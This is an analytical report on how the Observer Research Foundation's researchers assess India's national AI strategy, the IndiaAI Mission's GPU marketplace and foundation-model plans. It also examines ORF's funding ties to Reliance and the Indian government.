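# The Observer Research Foundation on India's national AI strategy and the IndiaAI Mission

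## ORF and the Indian AI policies it examines

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is a public policy think tank headquartered in New Delhi. It began work in 1990, when India was opening its economy, and has since moved from domestic reform into foreign policy, security, energy and technology. In recent years, several of its researchers have written at length about how India should build artificial intelligence (AI), who should pay for it, and how far the state should regulate it.

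ORF has written about four successive government policies, none of which is a law. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published a national AI strategy in 2018 and a set of principles for responsible AI in 2021. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the IndiaAI Mission, a spending programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024, and released the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025.

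### ORF's money and its ties to government

According to ORF's own history, the foundation met a need for an independent forum and brought economists and policymakers together to set out an agenda for reform. Journalists have focused on the role of business. The Caravan's *Readiness and Reliance* (2019) begins with Dhirubhai Ambani, the founder of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, who wanted his own newspaper after a 1986 series in the *Indian Express* alleged that Reliance had manipulated its share price and evaded duties. His son-in-law bought a struggling weekly in late 1988, and it reappeared in December 1989 as the *Observer of Business and Politics*. Baljit Kapoor, a founder member of ORF and still a trustee, had left *The Times of India* a month earlier to become a senior vice president of the Observer newspaper group. The two accounts are compatible, since a forum for economic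 reform could benefit both the country and a company with much to gain from reform.

ORF now has about 120 staff, further centres in Mumbai, Chennai and Kolkata, and affiliates in North America and the Middle East. It publishes the names of its donors every quarter. From April 2024 to March 2025, it declared Rs 36.98 crore (a crore is ten million) in domestic donations, of which Reliance Industries gave Rs 22.5 crore, or 61%. ORF also declared Rs 18.46 crore in foreign contributions for the same period, so Reliance supplied about 41% of the combined total.

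Reliance Industries' support has also varied from year to year. It gave Rs 21.3 crore in 2016–17, but in 2020–21 it and a sister company together gave less than half as much. Foreign gifts rose to Rs 29.5 crore in 2025–26, including Rs 19.1 crore from the Gates Foundation. The published list of domestic donations stops at March 2025, but Reliance's share of the total has probably fallen since then, unless it or other Indian donors changed their giving substantially.

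All of Reliance's funding for ORF in 2024–25 was core funding, which pays for the institution as a whole, while every other domestic donor funded a project. Core funding isn't tied to a particular study, but it makes salaries and buildings depend on one company, and losing project money would not have the same effect. Technology companies with an interest in Indian AI rules gave far less. Google, Microsoft and Facebook's Indian company together contributed about Rs 1.7 crore that year, or about 3% of the total. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, lists a 2026 grant to ORF of $50,000 for a policy brief on AI for inclusion and related activities.

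Two of the eight trustees on ORF's trustee page also hold posts in the Reliance group. Jagannatha Kumar, ORF's honorary treasurer, is chief executive of Reliance Foundation, the group's charitable arm, and B. Srinivasan is a group president at Reliance Industries who heads its corporate communications. In 2026 Reliance Foundation and ORF released a joint study of development work in 3,000 villages. Among other things, it evaluated a decade of the kind of programme that Reliance Foundation itself promotes.

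Reliance has offered to sell services to the IndiaAI Mission, a programme that ORF's researchers assess. The mission hires compute, meaning the chips, servers and data centres needed to train and run AI models, from private suppliers. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives*, a press release of 30 January 2025, names Jio Platforms, Reliance's digital subsidiary, among ten technically qualified bidders. Jio offered the lowest on-demand price in six of the thirty categories of chip. However, Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported that in mid-June 2025 Jio had yet to deploy its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, and had until 7 August to do so. The evidence therefore supports calling Jio a selected supplier, but does not show that it has supplied any compute.

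Reliance's stake extends beyond one tender. According to Republic World's *Reliance jIO Unveils Sovereign AI Backbone in Jamnagar*, the company plans to commission 120 megawatts of its own AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, with Nvidia supplying the chips and Google as a partner. Reliance therefore has reason to care how much compute the government subsidises, whether the government favours Indian suppliers, and how strictly it regulates what customers do with the machines.

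ORF's ties to government run mainly through the foreign ministry. Since 2016 the two have organised the Raisina Dialogue, an annual geopolitics conference in Delhi attended by presidents and prime ministers. The Caravan's *Parent Entity* (2020) reports that ORF carries much of the cost and organisation, while the ministry contributes official standing and some funding. It also notes that Dhruva Jaishankar, the son of the foreign minister S. Jaishankar, joined ORF in September 2019 to direct its new American initiative, four months after his father took office. DW's *Is India stifling liberal think tanks?* places ORF among the think tanks that have escaped government pressure while others have struggled with restrictions on foreign funding.

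The ministry is a small donor. It gave Rs 1.55 crore in 2024–25, under 3% of the total, down from Rs 5.2 crore the year before. Neither NITI Aayog nor MeitY, the two bodies responsible for the AI policies at issue, appears on the list of domestic donors between April 2016 and March 2025. ORF may have ties other than funding. Counterview's *Why is Al Jazeera refusing to say who owns ORF* (2024), a signed blog post, relays an Al Jazeera report that ORF has worked closely with NITI Aayog and the foreign ministry, but a second-hand remark is weak evidence for any claim about AI.

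Reliance, ORF's largest donor, has a commercial interest in policies that ORF's researchers discuss, and it could press that interest through two people on ORF's board. The donor lists and the composition of the board do not show that Reliance or a ministry ever shaped the conclusions of a paper on AI. ORF describes its work as non-partisan and independent, but this is weak evidence because ORF would be expected to say so whether or not it were true.

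ORF's ties to donors and the government help show which of its claims need outside support. If an ORF author argues that the state should spend more on compute and hire it from private companies, that advice coincides with a donor's interest and needs evidence from someone else. Funding is a less likely explanation when ORF authors argue for closer oversight of AI companies, since Reliance, Google and Microsoft would all bear some of the cost. ORF's closeness to the government raises a separate concern that its authors will go easy on flagship programmes, which readers can check by comparing what they write with what the government has done.

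### The authors and their views

ORF publishes under its researchers' names, and the arguments are theirs. The foundation says it wants to encourage voices "that fall in and those that question dominant narratives", and its main book on the subject follows that pattern. *India's AI Imperative* (Nandi, Chandola and Sarma, 2025) collects fifteen signed chapters on geopolitics, national capabilities, particular sectors and security. The editors hoped it would inform public policy but did not set out a joint programme that the contributors had to endorse.

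Anulekha Nandi, a fellow at ORF when the volume appeared, wrote its chapter on compute. Basu Chandola, an associate fellow, wrote on data, and Anirban Sarma, who directed ORF's Centre for Digital Societies, covered skills and education. Nandi and Chandola also wrote the chapter on institutions and governance with Debajyoti Chakravarty, and Sameer Patil wrote the one on national security. Samir Saran, ORF's president, writes on technology and geopolitics and wrote a book with Sarma about power and identity in the digital age. Siddharth Yadav, who wrote with Nandi about "collaborative self-reliance", and Rudra Chaudhuri are the others whose work on AI policy matters most here.

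In a chapter on India and the United States, Vivek Mishra and Pankaj Fanase suggest that American and European legal frameworks could serve as templates for India, while warning against over-regulation. Mishra was deputy director of ORF's strategic studies programme, but Fanase was a doctoral candidate at Jawaharlal Nehru University, so it would be a mistake to report their suggestion as ORF's position on AI law. The suggestion also fits poorly with the Indian government's preference for working through existing law.

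### The 2018 strategy

In the 2018–19 budget speech, the finance minister gave NITI Aayog the task of establishing a national programme on AI. NITI Aayog published the first of the four policies, the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, in 2018 under the slogan #AIforAll. Its premise was that markets left to themselves would adopt AI where it was profitable, which might not be where India most needed it. In agriculture, for example, NITI Aayog argued that private companies acting alone might find investment neither profitable nor efficient, so the government would have to lead.

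On that reasoning NITI Aayog picked five sectors by their social value: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transportation. (Nandi and colleagues gave chapters to the first four.) It then named five barriers to using AI at scale:

- a lack of broad expertise in AI research and application
- the absence of data ecosystems that would give developers access to usable data
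- the high cost of resources and low awareness of AI
- weak privacy and security, including a lack of formal rules on anonymising data
- the absence of a collaborative approach to adopting and applying AI

NITI Aayog proposed two tiers of research institution. Centres of Research Excellence would pursue basic knowledge, and International Centres of Transformational AI would turn research into applications, with private companies closely involved. Both would use shared computing infrastructure. A National AI Marketplace would let buyers and sellers trade data, data labelling and finished models, on the theory that a working market would reveal both prices and good methods. To address ethical questions, NITI Aayog suggested an ethics council at each research centre, a data protection framework and rules for individual sectors.

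The plan depended on India's position as a latecomer to AI. NITI Aayog accepted that India was some way from regularly producing pioneering AI, and proposed adapting technology from elsewhere to Indian needs while building long-term research capacity. Other developing countries could then use the solutions that worked in India. Nandi and Yadav have since interpreted the strategy as collaborative self-reliance, which means using foreign technology and partners now while building Indian capabilities to replace them.

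The 2018 document was less of a strategy than its title implies. In the introduction, Amitabh Kant, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, called it a discussion paper and an "essential pre-read". He wrote that "specifics (e.g. execution and financial implications) have been consciously avoided" because the recommendations needed wider consultation. It therefore had no budget or execution plan. Judging the strategy by what India built in the following years means judging proposals that the government had not yet agreed to fund.

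### From principles to a budget

NITI Aayog returned to the ethical part of the subject in February 2021, with an approach document on responsible AI. It set out seven principles for managing AI systems:

1. safety and reliability
2. equality
3. inclusivity and non-discrimination
4. privacy and security
5. transparency
6. accountability
7. protection and reinforcement of positive human values

Some of the principles overlap. The equality principle requires a system to treat people in the same relevant circumstances alike, and the non-discrimination principle forbids it from denying someone an opportunity because of their identity, so a biased lending model could breach both. The seventh principle, on positive human values, is the hardest to test because people disagree about which values are positive. A second paper, in August 2021, discussed how government and companies might put the principles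 into practice. Neither paper created legal duties or penalties.

Money arrived three years later. In an answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, the government gave 7 March 2024 as the date on which the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. The outlay is Rs 10,372 crore, or roughly 1.25 billion US dollars at the exchange rate of the time, spread over five years. A division of the Digital India Corporation, which sits under MeitY, carries out the work through seven pillars:

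- IndiaAI Compute Capacity gives start-ups, researchers and public bodies access to GPUs through private cloud suppliers.
- The IndiaAI Innovation Centre supports Indian foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks.
- The IndiaAI Datasets Platform is meant to make public sector data easier to find and ready for use in AI.
- The IndiaAI Application Development Initiative funds applications for public problems. Its first challenge drew over 900 applications, and MeitY announced 18 selected projects in January 2025.
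- IndiaAI FutureSkills pays for AI education and training.
- IndiaAI Startup Financing supports companies from the pre-seed stage through to growth.
- Safe and Trusted AI funds work on matters such as bias, auditing and privacy. MeitY placed the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which it announced in January 2025, under this pillar.

Several of the pillars address barriers that NITI Aayog identified in 2018, notably in expertise, data and the cost of resources. The important change was that officials now had a budget and an agency accountable for it. However, the descriptions above mix intentions with results. In an answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024) nine months after approval, the government reported a plan and a final list of features for the datasets platform, but not a working platform.

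*India's AI Imperative* misdates the Mission twice, to 2023 in one chapter and to July 2024 in another. The errors make little difference to the volume's general arguments, but they would distort any estimate of how quickly the government moved from approval to spending. Nandi and colleagues make a larger error in the editors' note, where they write that AI adoption should help India become a 26-trillion-dollar economy by 2027. India's economy was about four trillion dollars in 2025. The article they cite has "India@100" in its title, a reference to the centenary of independence in 2047, so the editors appear to have dated the projection twenty years too early. Dates and forecasts in the volume are best checked against the original documents.

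MeitY released the last of the four policies, the India AI Governance Guidelines, on 5 November 2025. Like the 2021 principles, the guidelines are non-binding.

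## Collaborative self-reliance as a reading of the national strategy

In *Digital Dreams, Real Challenges*, Nandi and Yadav (2024) argue that India's various AI policies share one approach, which they call collaborative self-reliance. ORF published the paper in May 2024, two months after the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. Nandi and Yadav name the 2018 strategy among the documents that guide the mission, but they use "collaborative self-reliance" to describe government policy as a whole, including the semiconductor programme and agreements with foreign companies. They also recommend that the government take the approach further.

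### From layers of technology to a national policy

The argument starts with how companies build AI. Applications run on models, which developers build with platforms and software libraries such as Amazon Web Services or Google's TensorFlow, and all of this needs data and compute. Nandi and Yadav hold that a few firms, mostly American, control the lower layers. They expect this control to last because large and varied datasets make a model more accurate and cheaper to train, which raises the owner's returns, and use of the model produces more data.

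An Indian start-up often has to collect its data from scratch. Venture capital firms rarely wait for that, so the start-up needs revenue from the outset and builds on an existing model, even one that fits Indian conditions poorly. India has data, but different institutions hold it in different formats, and little of it has the labels developers need. The country is also short of compute and capital, though it has many skilled people. Nandi and Yadav conclude that India should use the capabilities it has, work with partners on those it lacks, and build its own infrastructure and platforms.

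Full self-sufficiency would mean making chips, cloud services and models in India and giving up foreign ones, which would probably leave Indian developers with worse tools for years. Plain reliance would mean renting all of these from abroad for as long as the price was acceptable. Under collaborative self-reliance, India also rents them, at least at first, and the only difference is that it intends to replace some foreign suppliers later. How much the two approaches differ in practice therefore depends largely on whether the government has a plan to replace those suppliers.

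### The evidence on money and skills

Nandi and Yadav took their investment figures for 2022 from Stanford University's AI Index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the figures for 2025.

| Private AI investment (US$ billion) | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 47.36 | 285.88 |
| China | 13.41 | 12.41 |
| India | 3.24 | 4.09 |

American companies attracted about 15 times as much private money as Indian ones in 2022, and about 70 times as much in 2025. The shortage of capital that Nandi and Yadav described has therefore worsened relative to the United States, although Indian investment grew by about a quarter. The figures for China are harder to compare because they leave out state investment funds, which by one estimate that Stanford HAI cites put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

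The paper's comparison of public money is weaker. Nandi and Yadav compare the IndiaAI Mission's $1.2 billion with the $3.3 billion that the American government spent on AI contracts in 2022. Because the Indian sum covers five years and the American sum only one, the real gap is much larger than it looks.

Nandi and Yadav report that India had the highest AI skill penetration in the world, at 3.23 times the global average, and also a shortage of 213,000 AI professionals. These can both be true because the first figure measures how often LinkedIn users list AI skills on their profiles, while the second compares the supply of specialists with what employers want. The shortage figure is less reliable, because they took it from an article on the government's IndiaAI portal and do not explain who counts as an AI professional.

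Their data on open-source software suggest a similar gap between numbers and influence. Developers in India contributed 24% of the AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2022, compared with 14% for developers in the United States. But Indian projects received fewer stars (the site's equivalent of likes) than those from any other country or region in the comparison.

### Three national models and six recommendations

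Nandi and Yadav place India's approach between those of the United States and China. In their account, American technology companies led development with venture capital and little state direction. The Chinese government assigned particular capabilities to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and pushed them to share software, data and models with smaller firms. Both approaches worked, but Nandi and Yadav associate the first with overvalued companies and layoffs, and the second with a narrower range of innovation. They call India's approach "deliberative", meaning that the government consults experts and then supports both domestic capacity and partnerships.

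This contrast is less informative than it seems, because the American and Chinese models differ in who directs investment, whereas "deliberative" describes how a government makes decisions. A government could deliberate and then choose either of the other two models. Nandi and Yadav's account of Indian practice is more useful. They report that the state subsidises private companies and builds some public capacity of its own, in both AI compute and semiconductors.

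They make six recommendations:

1. Set common standards for all government data, so that small companies can combine datasets.
2. Draw up a roadmap for moving from foreign to Indian capabilities.
3. Direct public money to work that venture capital neglects, including foundation models and hardware.
4. Support open-source developers.
5. Keep researchers in India through better postgraduate support, facilities and patent procedures.
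6. Establish standards for managing trust, risk and security in AI systems.

The first and fourth would help Indian developers no matter who supplied the chips. The third is the most expensive, and the paper does not estimate its cost.

### Whether the idea was there in 2018

Collaborative self-reliance is a retrospective interpretation of the strategy, made six years later with the IndiaAI Mission in view. ORF's researchers did not describe the strategy this way when it appeared. In *In Pursuit of Autonomy*, Saran, Natarajan and Srikumar (2018) compared twelve national AI strategies and summarised India's in three pages. They expressly declined to rate countries because they thought what mattered was whether governments "put their money where their mouth is".

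This reading still has some basis in the original plans. Saran and colleagues recorded that NITI Aayog had identified eight countries as possible research partners, including the United States, Russia and Israel, and that Indian planners wanted fellowships to stop researchers from leaving. The plans therefore included both partnership abroad and capacity at home, but they gave no timetable for moving from one to the other, which is to be expected of a discussion paper.

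Critics outside ORF were quicker to judge the strategy. In June 2018 the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, published a response by Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018), *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*. They welcomed the strategy as an aspirational step but objected that it omitted manufacturing, services and defence, and that NITI Aayog had not called for public comments. They also wanted more investment in basic infrastructure, including rural electricity and roads, without which AI services would not reach the people they were meant for.

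Two of their objections bear on collaborative self-reliance. NITI Aayog had called India an ideal "test-bed" for AI, and Abraham and colleagues replied that a country without a comprehensive privacy law should not try out technologies whose effects nobody knew. Partnership with foreign companies carries this risk too, though Nandi and Yadav pay more attention to the risk of dependence. Abraham and colleagues also objected that the research plans ignored open-source software, open standards and open data. Nandi and Yadav agree on the value of open-source work, which they would use to reduce the power of large technology companies.

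Nandi (2025) revised the description of this history in a brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, calling policy since 2018 "a mix of deliberative and reactive". On the deliberative side, MeitY set up four expert committees, and seven working groups followed with recommendations in 2023 on matters such as compute, data and skills. Their work informed the budget for the IndiaAI Mission. On the reactive side, deepfakes of female celebrities prompted MeitY to intervene in December 2023, and biased outputs from foreign models preceded its March 2024 guidance on labelling.

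"Deliberative" is too generous a description of some of this process. The 2023 working groups covered much of what NITI Aayog had covered in 2018, and nearly six years passed between the strategy and the mission's budget. Consultation may have improved the programme, but Nandi does not show what the government learned in those years that justified the wait.

### Data and talent since 2024

India has made partial progress on data standards. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted an international framework for managing AI data in March 2024, six weeks before Nandi and Yadav's paper came out, and has also adopted four of the five parts of a series on data quality. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), at the Indian Institute of Science, reports both steps in a brief that Amazon Web Services supported. These standards help an organisation describe and check its data. A national data governance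 policy was supposed to set rules for sharing data across government, but it is still a draft. The Centre also notes that many datasets on the government's open data portal are PDFs or poorly documented spreadsheets.

The IndiaAI Mission launched its datasets platform, AIKosh, on 6 March 2025, according to an official answer to the Rajya Sabha. *Accessing AI Data*, from the Delhi research institute IMPRI, reports that the platform grew from about 300 datasets at launch to 5,500 in December 2025 and 13,970 in August 2026. Use has also grown, but the 55,706 downloads by August average only about four per dataset. IMPRI's *IndiaAI Datasets Platform (AIKosh) 2025* identifies gaps in standardisation, documentation and user support, any of which could put developers off. Nandi and Yadav asked for data that developers could combine, and the number of datasets is a poor measure of whether they can.

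ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) draws on the latest AI Index, which ranks India first for skill penetration, at 3.0 times the global average, and second to the United States for AI authors and inventors, with 50,460. But India also had the largest net outflow of AI talent of any country in the data. The index still describes India as moving towards being a net importer, largely because far fewer researchers now move to the United States. If that continues, India may keep more of its researchers without having done much to make staying attractive.

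Suri (2025), in *The Missing Pieces in India’s AI Puzzle*, makes the case that the government has neglected these areas. Writing for Carnegie India, the Delhi centre of an American think tank, Suri argues that officials concentrated on compute and, to some extent, Indian-language models, while talent, data and research received too little attention and money. About Rs 4,500 crore of the IndiaAI Mission's budget goes to infrastructure. Suri contrasts this with roughly Rs 990 crore for three research centres, or about $7 million a year for each. (Suri treats the centres as part of the mission, but Nandi and Yadav record that the government invited proposals for them, with the same outlay, in November 2023, before the mission existed.)

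Suri agrees with ORF's Nandi and Yadav on much of the diagnosis but differs over data. They begin with the government's own records, whereas Suri doubts that a single official platform can meet developers' needs and would encourage several private marketplaces, with data from Indian companies such as Jio, Airtel and Flipkart. The slow uptake of AIKosh gives that doubt some support. But private marketplaces have a weakness too, because large Indian companies have as much reason as foreign ones to keep valuable data from their competitors.

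### When partnership deepens dependence

Nandi and Yadav want India to depend less on large technology companies, but they do not define how much less would count as success. A good test is whether Indian users could change suppliers at a bearable cost if a foreign company raised its prices or its government restricted exports. The share of technology made in India would be a misleading measure, since a country could raise it by forcing people to use inferior products.

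Bhashini, MeitY's translation platform, made India more independent in language technology but left it reliant on an American company for computing. Nandi and Yadav cite the platform as a sign that the government intends to move to Indian technology. Indian universities and research groups supplied data and models for it, which India could take elsewhere. But when the paper appeared, Bhashini ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

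The terms of a partnership matter for the same reason. Nandi and Yadav list an agreement with Meta to make its open models available to Indian developers and another with IBM for access to its watsonx platform. If relations break down, developers can keep using an open model they have downloaded, but those who have built on a hosted platform may have to start again. Nandi and Yadav also list a plan by Nvidia and Jio Platforms, a subsidiary of ORF's largest donor, to develop an Indian-language model. Such deals can give start-ups an Indian supplier without making India any less dependent on Nvidia.

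The argument also contains a tension. If using a model produces data that strengthens its owner, as Nandi and Yadav maintain, then every year of partnership may make the foreign partner harder to replace. Collaboration leads to self-reliance only if Indian capabilities improve faster than the cost of switching rises. Recent foreign investment makes this harder to assume. In 2025 Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, and Amazon pledged over $35 billion by 2030, though Amazon's sum also covers logistics. Together, the two pledges are about 40 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

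The second recommendation calls for a roadmap that would "identify timelines and milestones", but the paper proposes none. Nandi and Yadav describe their work as an overview that could not examine each policy in depth, which partly explains the omission. Another likely reason is that India does not control some of the important dates, such as when it can buy advanced chips or when a domestic manufacturer can make comparable ones. Neither reason applies to government data, where ministries could commit to a deadline now.

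Conditions could replace dates where dates are impossible to set. The Centre for Society and Policy suggests that public buyers favour Indian-designed hardware once it reaches a minimum level of performance. It recommends secure and varied foreign supply in the meantime, arguing that control "need not require complete technological self-sufficiency". This argument is close to Nandi and Yadav's position, but it also suits Amazon, which sells cloud computing and supported the work. The proposed performance threshold is more useful because anyone could check whether a product had met it.

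### Chaudhuri's case for adoption

Rudra Chaudhuri, now a vice president of ORF, puts much less weight on building models. In December 2026 remarks in Webindia123's *India poised to become global model for large-scale AI adoption*, Chaudhuri compared advanced models to engines, which are of little use without roads. The United States and China are competing to build the best models. India's opportunity, in this view, is to bring AI to farmers, teachers and businesses at scale, and success should mean better lives for them. Chaudhuri also expects models to become commodities, whether Chinese, French or American.

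If that forecast is right, India has much less reason to build expensive foundation models, because a buyer with many similar suppliers depends on none of them. The AI Index figures in ThePrint offer some support for the forecast, showing that American and Chinese models traded the lead several times between early 2025 and March 2026. High investment also does not guarantee wide adoption. Stanford HAI ranks the United States only 24th for the share of people who use generative AI, despite its enormous lead in funding.

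According to the same report, adoption rises strongly with income per person, which is a reason for caution because India's is low. ThePrint cites surveys in which 84% of Indian students and more than 80% of employees say they use AI, but these groups include few of the farmers Chaudhuri has in mind. The surveys also don't show whether AI raised anyone's crop yields or exam results. Competition between models would not remove dependence on the companies that supply the chips and cloud services. Chaudhuri's roads still need the data standards and local datasets that Nandi and Yadav called for, and a health or farming service that keeps its users' records in one company's system will be hard to move however cheap rival models become.

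## Public compute and Indian foundation models

The government has allocated about 44% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget to compute. In "Building India's AI Compute Infrastructure", a chapter in the January 2025 volume by Nandi and colleagues, Nandi asks how the government should use this money. It could own the machines, or buy capacity from private suppliers and share it among start-ups and researchers.

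### Owning or buying

The experts Nandi cites against government ownership worried about sunk costs. India was far behind global standards in computing, and a government can't recover what it spends on machines that nobody uses. GPUs age quickly, so an owner has to keep replacing them. The experts thought private companies were better placed to carry these risks and deal with customers.

India already had some experience of public ownership. In 2023 the government launched AIRAWAT, an AI supercomputer at the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a state research body in Pune. According to the AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the power of technology companies, the government chose a central public facility to avoid depending on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. AIRAWAT's prices were competitive and start-ups got a discount. But it had only 656 GPUs, all from Nvidia,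 while Meta and Microsoft trained models on machines with more than 10,000. Nandi adds that AIRAWAT had recently suffered data loss and a maintenance failure. These troubles suggest that C-DAC would have struggled with a much larger machine, though problems with one machine don't prove that public ownership must fail.

Nandi still favours some public ownership. She argues that it leaves the country with assets, lets public institutions learn to run large systems, and gives academics computing power they could not otherwise get. Her example is AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, which developed language models with the start-up Sarvam. The two trained the models on C-DAC's supercomputers, with grants from charities and companies, and Nandi thinks public machines make such work less dependent on donors.

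The example supports public funding better than public ownership. AI4Bharat needed cheap computing time, which the government could also have bought from a private supplier. The point about assets is also weak, because an old GPU may be worth very little. Institutional learning is a better reason for public ownership, since officials who have run a large cluster are harder to overcharge when they rent one.

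Mohanty (2024), in *Compute for India*, described similar disagreements after a closed meeting that Carnegie India held with officials, executives, founders and researchers. Mohanty concluded that only a partnership with private companies could build compute on a national scale, but wanted separate clusters for academic science and for sensitive uses such as defence.

### Nandi's three-part strategy

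Nandi would combine public investment, a marketplace for private compute and support for domestic hardware. She points to start-ups that design chips with RISC-V, an open processor architecture that the government has promoted since 2022, but accepts that such chips may not scale to advanced AI. She also likes Open Cloud Compute, a project to link 10,000 very small data centres across the country. It was still a proof of concept in January 2025, and poor power supply and slow internet outside the biggest cities were obstacles.

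The government has since acted in each area. State-funded supercomputers had a combined capacity of 68 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) in September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). Mohanty put the figure at about 25 in 2024. The government has also ordered an AI system of about 1,100 petaflops for its own data centre in Delhi. That figure may not be comparable with the 68 petaflops, because makers of AI machines often count less precise arithmetic.

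Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026) reports a new semiconductor programme worth Rs 127,000 crore, about 12 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Three Indian chip projects had begun commercial production by August 2026, whereas the AI Now Institute had found no working fabrication plant in early 2024. But the institute noted that incentives at the time covered simpler chips, for products such as phones and cars, and that India was far from being able to make GPUs. More domestic chip production may therefore not reduce the Mission's dependence on Nvidia.

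### How the GPU scheme works

Most of the Mission's GPUs come through the marketplace. Companies bid to supply them at an hourly price, and the lowest bid, known as L1, is the benchmark for each kind of chip. The approved suppliers buy and run the machines. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply for time on them, and the government pays part of the bill, up to half under the plan Nandi describes.

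Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) gives an average lowest-bid (L1) price of nearly Rs 115 per GPU hour after three rounds of bidding, and about Rs 140 for Nvidia's H100. At the H100 price, a start-up that used 100 GPUs for 30 days would owe about Rs 1 crore, or half that with the full subsidy. The newspaper reports 14 successful bidders, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. The government had told parliament in August that there were 15.

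The Mission's exact outlay is Rs 10,371.92 crore, and 44% of that is about Rs 4,564 crore. Divided among 38,000 GPUs, that is an average of roughly Rs 12 lakh (1.2 million rupees) each.

The average of Rs 12 lakh per GPU is a five-year budget divided by the number of GPUs on one date, although that number keeps changing and some of the money is for other computing costs. It is not the purchase price of a GPU, because the suppliers buy the chips and the government pays for time on them. At Rs 115 an hour, Rs 12 lakh would rent one GPU for about 14 months of continuous use, or 28 months if the user paid half. Hourly rates also vary widely between chips. One official gave Rs 168 as an example for AMD's MI300X and Rs 57 for Intel's Gaudi 2.

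### Weak demand

Mohanty warned in 2024 that nobody had reliable data on how much compute India was using, and that there might not be enough customers for new GPUs. Most Indian start-ups seemed to need compute for inference (running a finished model), which takes much less than training one. Nandi made the same observation and urged the government to assess demand.

The warning proved right in October 2026, when a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government was therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell capacity abroad at commercial rates. Three months earlier, the IT minister had promised to add more compute capacity, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

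Much of the capacity may be idle, judging by the government's own figures. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects by August. Running nonstop, 38,000 GPUs would supply about 333 million hours a year, so the sanctioned time is less than 3% of one year's capacity. The true share is probably higher, because the total may leave out the teams building foundation models, who are likely to be the heaviest users. But even ten times as many hours would leave most of the capacity unused.

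At Rs 115 each, those 9.3 million hours would cost about Rs 107 crore, a small fraction of the compute budget. This estimate covers only one part of the spending. The parliamentary reply, as ANI reported it, listed hours and projects but not the amount spent.

The latest bidding round, for another 10,000 GPUs, moves more of the risk to the state. The government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and allocate it as people apply. Buying every hour at Rs 115 would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the Mission's entire compute budget, so the government must be expecting a much lower price, fewer hours or extra money.

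The new terms also weaken the case for buying compute from a supplier rather than owning the machines. Opponents of public ownership wanted to avoid sunk costs, but if demand stays low or better chips appear, the government will already have paid for the old ones, and the supplier will keep the machines.

Two of Nandi's smaller proposals could help. She recommends a user forum, based on a European proposal for supercomputer users to form a body, with its own membership and rules, to advise funders. Its members could tell MeitY why researchers and start-ups are not applying. She also suggests competitive research grants for supercomputer access, tied to national priorities. If GPUs are idle, though, the grants should probably pay for researchers and data as well as machine time.

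### The comparison with Meta

To show how far companies had outgrown governments, Nandi compared the Mission's original target of 10,000 GPUs with the 600,000 that Meta planned to have by 2025. Her source, Mohanty, had written of capacity equivalent to 600,000 H100s, which measures computing power, not the number of chips.

India passed its target easily. ANI's *India AI Mission Builds Foundation with 38K GPUs, Indigenous Models* (2026) put the total at over 38,000 GPUs in February 2026, and the new round should take it to about 48,000. Measured against the Meta figure that Nandi used, the gap has shrunk from 60 to 1 to about 16 to 1, and would fall to between 12 and 13 to 1 after the new round. This comparison favours India because the Meta figure is a forecast from 2024 and the Indian total includes chips less powerful than the H100, but it also leaves out GPUs that Indian companies run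 outside the Mission.

The total also matters less than how the GPUs are connected. During training, chips must constantly exchange updated weights (the numbers a model learns), so they need very fast links. GPUs spread across 14 suppliers can serve many small projects, but they can't easily train one large model together. An Indian team building such a model needs several thousand GPUs in one place, and a national total doesn't show whether it can get them.

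### What it costs to train a model

Nandi writes that training a model like ChatGPT costs between $500,000 and $4.6 million. She also writes that training takes three times as long as inference because the training data are about 3 million times larger than a prompt. Both statements come from *Navigating the High Cost of AI Compute*, an April 2023 article by the American venture capital firm a16z, but the second is garbled.

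The article uses the rule of thumb that a model with *p* parameters needs about 2*p* operations to process one token (a word or part of a word) and about 6*p* to train on one. Training therefore takes three times as long *per token*. But the training data for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, were about 300 million times longer than a typical prompt, so the whole training run took about a billion times as long as a single response. Nandi left out "per token" and turned 300 million into 3 million. Her conclusion that training needs large clusters is correct, but it follows from a16z's numbers, not hers.

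Her cost range applies to a single training run of GPT-3, and a16z cautioned that developers would probably need several. The range was also old by 2025. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the cloud company Lambda estimated the cost at over $4.6 million when GPT-3 came out. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* found that the cost of training leading models on rented hardware was growing 2.6-fold a year, which would multiply it by about 46 in four years. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* gives a broader average of about $18 million for the final training run of a "notable" model between 2022 and 2025.

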